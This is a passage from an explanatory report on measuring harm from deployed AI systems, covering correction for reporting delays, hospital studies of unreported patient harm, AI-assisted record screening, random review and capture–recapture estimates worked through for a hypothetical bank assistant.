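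The latest uncorrected counts are 87, 102, 75 and 50, which make the system look twice as safe as it was in April. The corrected figures are 87, 114, 100 and 100, so any improvement since April is small enough to be due to chance.

Correcting very early counts is risky because dividing by the share of reports expected so far also magnifies random variation. With 50 reports, when half are expected to have arrived, the 95% interval for the final number is roughly 74 to 132. With five reports, when a tenth are expected to have arrived, it is about 16 to 117. Both intervals assume the company knows the expected share exactly.

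The correction estimates only how many reports will eventually arrive. To estimate how many harmful events occurred, an analyst still has to divide that number by the probability that a harmful event is reported. In Michigan, even a perfect forecast of appeals would have levelled off at around 5,000, because the people accused in most of the other 44,000 wrong findings were never going to appeal.

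### When past delays are a poor guide

**A new system has no delay history.** Six months after a launch, every report on file has arrived within six months, so delays look short even if many are long. Broe's objection came nine months after the finding, so such a file would not have included it. The analyst can borrow the delay pattern of an older product, but the wrong pattern can badly distort the estimate. Suppose 50 reports arrive in the first three months. If half of all reports arrive by then, the total will be 100, but if only a tenth do, it will be 500. Calculating the total under several plausible patterns and publishing the range is safer.

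**Publicity changes how fast people report.** Suppose half of all reports normally arrive within three months, so the usual correction doubles the three-month count. If a news story prompts people to complain sooner and 80% arrive by then, a month that will eventually produce 100 reports will already have 80, and the correction will give an estimate of 160. If the story also attracts 20 false reports, the correction doubles those too, and the estimate reaches 200.

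People may also report harms that happened a year earlier. Those reports make past delays look longer, so the correction for recent months becomes too large. An analyst can spot this if each report gives the dates of both the harm and the report, because the number of reports about many different months will rise in the same week. Without the date of the harm, which is missing from about a third of reports on AI medical devices, the analyst can't tell old harms from new ones.

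**Companies replace models before most reports about them arrive.** By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or about one every ten weeks. Suppose use is steady and half of the outstanding reports arrive every three months. A company that replaces a version after ten weeks would then have received only about 22% of the reports that the version's use will eventually produce.

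The old version's delays may not apply to the new one either. For example, each month of use might lead to 50 reports about an obvious fault, all within three months, and 50 about a subtle fault, all later. An update then cuts reports about the obvious fault to 10 and leaves the subtle one alone. After three months there are 10 reports. The usual correction assumes, from the old version, that half of the reports have arrived, so it predicts a total of 20, but the true total will be 60.

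A company can also count late reports against the wrong version. Users rarely know which version they had, but if they can give the date of the conversation, the company can usually look it up. The date may not be enough during a gradual release like the one on April 24 and 25, when only some users had the new version, so the company needs a log of which version produced each reply.

A company that only wants to know whether a new version is better can compare versions at the same age, for instance by counting the reports each received within three months of use. In the table above, those counts are 40, 60, 50 and 50. This method doesn't require an estimate of the final total, but it would miss the subtle fault in the example, because no reports of that fault arrive within three months.

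## Estimating unreported failures with random review

Random review can reveal harmful events that nobody ever reports, which correcting for delay can't. The best evidence of how much random review adds comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared staff incident reports with expert review of the same patients' records.

### Harm that hospital staff did not report

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. After an initial screening for signs of harm, doctors read the records of 420 cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The events ranged from death to temporary harm that needed treatment. Known side effects also counted, so not all of the events involved a mistake.

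The investigators then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting systems contained the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and staff had reported 40 of them, or 14% (95% confidence interval 10% to 18%). Staff were no better at reporting the most serious harm, and had reported 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The true share may be a little higher, since hospitals were looking for reports about two years old and may have missed some.

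The reporting probability varied enormously with the type of event:

| Event | Found by doctors | Reported by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Delirium or confusion linked to medication | 29 | 7 |
| Less severe pressure ulcer | 19 | 5 |
| Low blood sugar linked to medication | 17 | 2 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |

A fall happens at a definite moment, and hospitals often train staff to report it. Fluid overload is easier to miss. A hospital that set its priorities by counting reports would work on falls and ignore fluid overload, which was almost five times as common in the sample. Hospital administrators thought staff had probably not considered 62% of the 293 events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind staff normally reported but had not this time.

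Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, found an even lower reporting probability at three large US hospitals with advanced safety programs. They counted any unintended physical injury from medical care that needed extra monitoring or treatment, or that led to death. Reviewers searched the records of 795 patients for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result, investigated each one, and found 354 events. A computer search of the diagnosis codes assigned at discharge found 35 more. Staff had reported 4, or 1% of the 393 events found in total.

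The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger method, partly funded the study, and all the researchers had some connection with the institute. But at one of the hospitals, a separate team also read everything available about each patient. The trigger method identified 94.9% of the patients whom this team judged to have suffered harm, the diagnosis codes 5.8%, and staff reports none. Kennerly, Kudyakov and da Graca (2014) likewise estimated that voluntary reports and similar codes would have revealed under 5% of the harm in a large Texas hospital system.

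### Has reporting improved?

The Inspector General later repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Doctors found that 25% of them had suffered harm, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022). In the follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, investigators again asked hospitals what they had on record. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%) and missed 49%. Investigators couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%, so the true capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

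The fall in missed events from 86% to 49% may be an improvement, as TechTarget called it, but it may have little to do with staff becoming more willing to file reports. The later study also counted events as captured if hospitals had found them through other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals had identified 54% of the 94 captured events in medical record reviews and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients.

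Hospitals share even less of this information with outside bodies. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

*Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety* (Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras, 2025) reports a similar gap at a Portuguese hospital centre. A review of 360 randomly chosen records found 564 adverse events during hospital stays, compared with 50 staff reports. The definition of an adverse event was broad, and 84 of the events were uses of physical restraints and 81 were readmissions within thirty days. Without those two categories, 399 events remain, or about eight for every staff report.

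### Searching records with AI

Reviewing the 360 Portuguese records took about 164 hours, an average of 27 minutes each. AI can be much faster. Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, tested an LLM-based tool on 300 ambulance records of children whose hearts had stopped. Two expert doctors had independently checked each record for errors in giving epinephrine (adrenaline) and found 34 overdoses.

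A language model working alone found 32 of the 34 overdoses, but it also flagged 28 records in which the doctors had found no overdose. The researchers then limited the model to extracting facts, such as the child's weight and the dose, and had ordinary code apply the medical rules. This system found 31 of the overdoses with only 4 false alarms. It took less than a minute per record, while the doctors took more than ten.

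False alarms become a bigger problem when harm is rarer. The review *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes an AI system that found about 95% of adverse events in cancer patients' records and correctly cleared about 94% of the visits without one, but only about 15% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that roughly 1% of visits involved an adverse event. In 10,000 visits, the system would flag about 105 of 110 real events, along with almost 600 visits without one. The review concludes that staff should use such flags to decide which records to read, rather than as final counts.

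### A bank assistant with a million conversations

A bank could use the same approach on a customer-service assistant. Suppose the assistant has 1,000,000 conversations in a quarter, and 20,000 are flagged because a customer complained, the assistant passed the conversation to staff, or staff corrected it. The other 980,000 have no flag.

Reviewers read 1,000 of the 20,000 flagged conversations, drawn at random, and find 300 (30%) harmful. That implies 20,000 × 0.30 = 6,000 harmful conversations among those flagged. They also read 2,000 of the 980,000 unflagged conversations and find 10 (0.5%) harmful, which implies another 980,000 × 0.005 = 4,900. The total is about 10,900 harmful conversations, or 1.1% of all conversations. About 55% of the harmful conversations were flagged.

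In general, if N is the number of conversations in a group, n the number reviewed and x the number that reviewers find harmful:

**total harmful = N₁ × (x₁ ÷ n₁) + N₂ × (x₂ ÷ n₂)**

Group 1 is the flagged conversations and group 2 the unflagged ones. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares found harmful, the standard error of the total is:

**√[N₁² × p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + N₂² × p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]**

The standard error is about 290 for the flagged group and about 1,550 for the unflagged group. Because the formula squares these before adding them, the combined standard error is about 1,570, hardly more than the unflagged group's alone. The ten unflagged failures account for 97% of the variance.

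The usual method of adding and subtracting two standard errors is inaccurate when a result depends on only ten cases. An exact interval for ten failures in 2,000 conversations gives a range of 2,350 to 9,000 harmful unflagged conversations. With the flagged group included, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 8,300 to 15,000. The flags may have caught between 40% and 72% of the harmful conversations.

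Each unflagged failure stands for 490 conversations, and each flagged failure for only 20. If chance had put thirteen failures in the unflagged sample instead of ten, the total would have been about 12,400 and the share caught 49%. The bank should therefore spend any extra effort on unflagged conversations:

| Conversations reviewed | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|
| 3,000 drawn from all conversations, ignoring flags | 1,900 |
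| 1,000 flagged, 2,000 unflagged | 1,570 |
| 4,000 flagged, 2,000 unflagged | 1,550 |
| 350 flagged, 2,650 unflagged | 1,430 |
| 1,000 flagged, 8,000 unflagged | 830 |

Reading 6,000 more unflagged conversations would nearly halve the standard error, while reading 3,000 more flagged ones would barely reduce it. At five minutes each, the unflagged conversations would take 500 hours to read.

The original sample of 3,000 is enough to show that the flags miss a large part of the harm, but not to track small changes. The difference between two such quarterly estimates has a standard error of about 2,200, so a rise or fall of less than about 4,400, or 40% of the total, could easily be due to chance.

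### Adding an AI screen

An AI screen could make the 2,000 reviews of unflagged conversations more informative. Suppose the bank runs one over all 980,000 unflagged conversations, and it performs as well as Trujillo and colleagues' system did on overdoses. It would flag about 19,100 conversations, about 4,500 of them harmful, and miss about 430 harmful ones among the 961,000 it cleared.

Reviewers could then read 1,000 conversations from each of these two groups. The standard error for the unflagged conversations would fall from about 1,550 to about 700, with no extra reading. Reviewers would probably find at most one harmful conversation among the 1,000 cleared ones. If they found none, the rule for zero reports on medical devices would still allow for up to about 2,900 harmful conversations in that group.

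A bank's screen probably wouldn't perform that well. A child's weight determines the right dose of epinephrine, but no such rule can identify every misleading answer about a mortgage. The bank can check how well its screen works only if reviewers keep reading some of the conversations the screen clears.

AI developers already search live conversations in this way. OpenAI did so to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent, and Anthropic to estimate how often Claude could distort a user's view of reality. No bank appears to have published a review that combines flagged and unflagged conversations with its assistant.

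### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture takes less work and uses only failures that the bank has already found. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose staff audits find 600 harmful conversations and customer complaints find 500, with 100 on both lists. The audits therefore found 100 of the 500 failures that customers complained about, or 20%. If the audits were equally likely to find any other failure, their 600 are 20% of the total, which must be 3,000:

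**total = failures found by A × failures found by B ÷ failures found by both**

In this example, the estimate is 600 × 500 ÷ 100 = 3,000 failures. The two lists contain 1,000 different failures, which leaves 2,000 on neither list. The 95% interval is roughly 2,500 to 3,500, which looks much better than the result of random review. Nobody had to read thousands of harmless conversations to get it.

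But this interval assumes that the two channels work independently, and they rarely do. An obvious failure, such as charging a customer twice, is likely to appear on both lists. A subtle one, such as failing to mention a cheaper loan, may appear on neither. The figures below produce exactly the same lists:

| | Obvious failures | Subtle failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 500 | 6,000 | 6,500 |
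| Found by audits | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Found by complaints | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Found by both | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Capture–recapture estimate | 500 | 6,000 | 3,000 |

Within each type, the channels are independent and the estimate is right. When the analyst combines the types, 80 of the 100 matches are obvious failures, and the estimate falls to less than half the true number. Estimating each type separately corrects this if the analyst knows which types matter and each has enough matches, but it can't account for failures that neither channel could find.

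The estimate will also be too low if a report in one channel prompts a report in the other. When a customer complains, a clerk may correct the assistant's answer, so the same failure appears as both a complaint and an override. If every complaint led to a correction, all 500 complaints would be on both lists, and the formula would return 600, the number of failures staff had corrected.

The estimate is too high when channels find different kinds of failure. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a systematic review, notes that one detection method may miss an event that another identifies. In Classen and colleagues' study, the counts for the three methods add up exactly to the total of 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method. With no matches, the formula divides by zero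 and the estimate is infinite. Poor record-keeping also makes the estimate too high. If the bank fails to recognise 20 of the 100 matches, perhaps because complaints don't identify the conversation, the estimate rises from 3,000 to 3,750.

Random review avoids dependence because a failure's chance of being sampled doesn't depend on how obvious it is. A bank that can't afford a full review every quarter could run one each year and use it to check its capture–recapture estimates.

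### When reviewers are wrong or disagree

Reviewers can also make mistakes. If they wrongly judge 0.5% of harmless conversations to be harmful, they will report about ten failures in 2,000 unflagged conversations even if there are none.

If the bank knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can correct for them:

**true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)**

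Suppose reviewers catch 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly label 0.2% of harmless ones as harmful. Correcting for these errors raises the estimated number of harmful conversations from 6,000 to about 7,500 among flagged conversations, and lowers it from 4,900 to about 3,700 among unflagged ones. The estimated total barely changes, but the share that was flagged rises from 55% to 67%.

A panel can easily recheck ten supposed failures and remove the false alarms. Learning what reviewers missed is harder and requires a second reading of conversations they cleared or a test with planted errors. Reviewers should not know which conversations were flagged, because they may look harder for harm where a customer has complained.

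Trained reviewers often agree on well-defined errors. The doctors in Trujillo and colleagues' study had an agreement score of 0.96 for wrong doses and 0.85 for delays. But they were more lenient than the software about rounding, which mattered for doses at the overdose threshold. A bank would have to write equally specific rules for what counts as harm, and "misleading" is harder to define than "wrong dose".

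AI assistance can increase agreement between reviewers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026), reviewers searched clinical notes for skin reactions to cancer immunotherapy. Their agreement score rose from 0.50 without AI to 0.82 with it, and review time fell by about half. Accuracy also rose, from 0.77 to 0.88 on a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. The accuracy result matters because agreement alone could rise if both reviewers copied the same AI mistake.

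### Harm that leaves no trace

Reviewers can find only what is in the record. Classen and colleagues regard their count as a minimum, because staff don't document every injury. In 5% of the events in the Inspector General's 2012 study, symptoms appeared only after the patient had left hospital.

A bank conversation may contain even less evidence. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline for disputing a card payment, and the customer thanks it and leaves, a reviewer who reads only the conversation will see a satisfied customer. The reviewer needs the bank's rules to recognise the error, and the customer's account a few months later to learn whether the customer lost money. A bank could look up both for a few thousand sampled conversations, but it would still miss some losses, such as when a customer followed bad advice about an account at another bank.

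### Very rare harm

Random review also becomes impractical when harm is very rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, reviewers must read about three conversations divided by the harm rate:

| Harm rate | Harmful conversations per million | Conversations to review | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
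| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 300,000 | 25,000 |

The review in the last row would take one person about fourteen years and find perhaps three cases. If the harm is a customer losing their life savings, ten cases a quarter may still be far too many. An AI screen of every conversation might find most of these cases in a day. But to show that fewer than one in 100,000 of the conversations it cleared was harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 of them and find no harmful ones.
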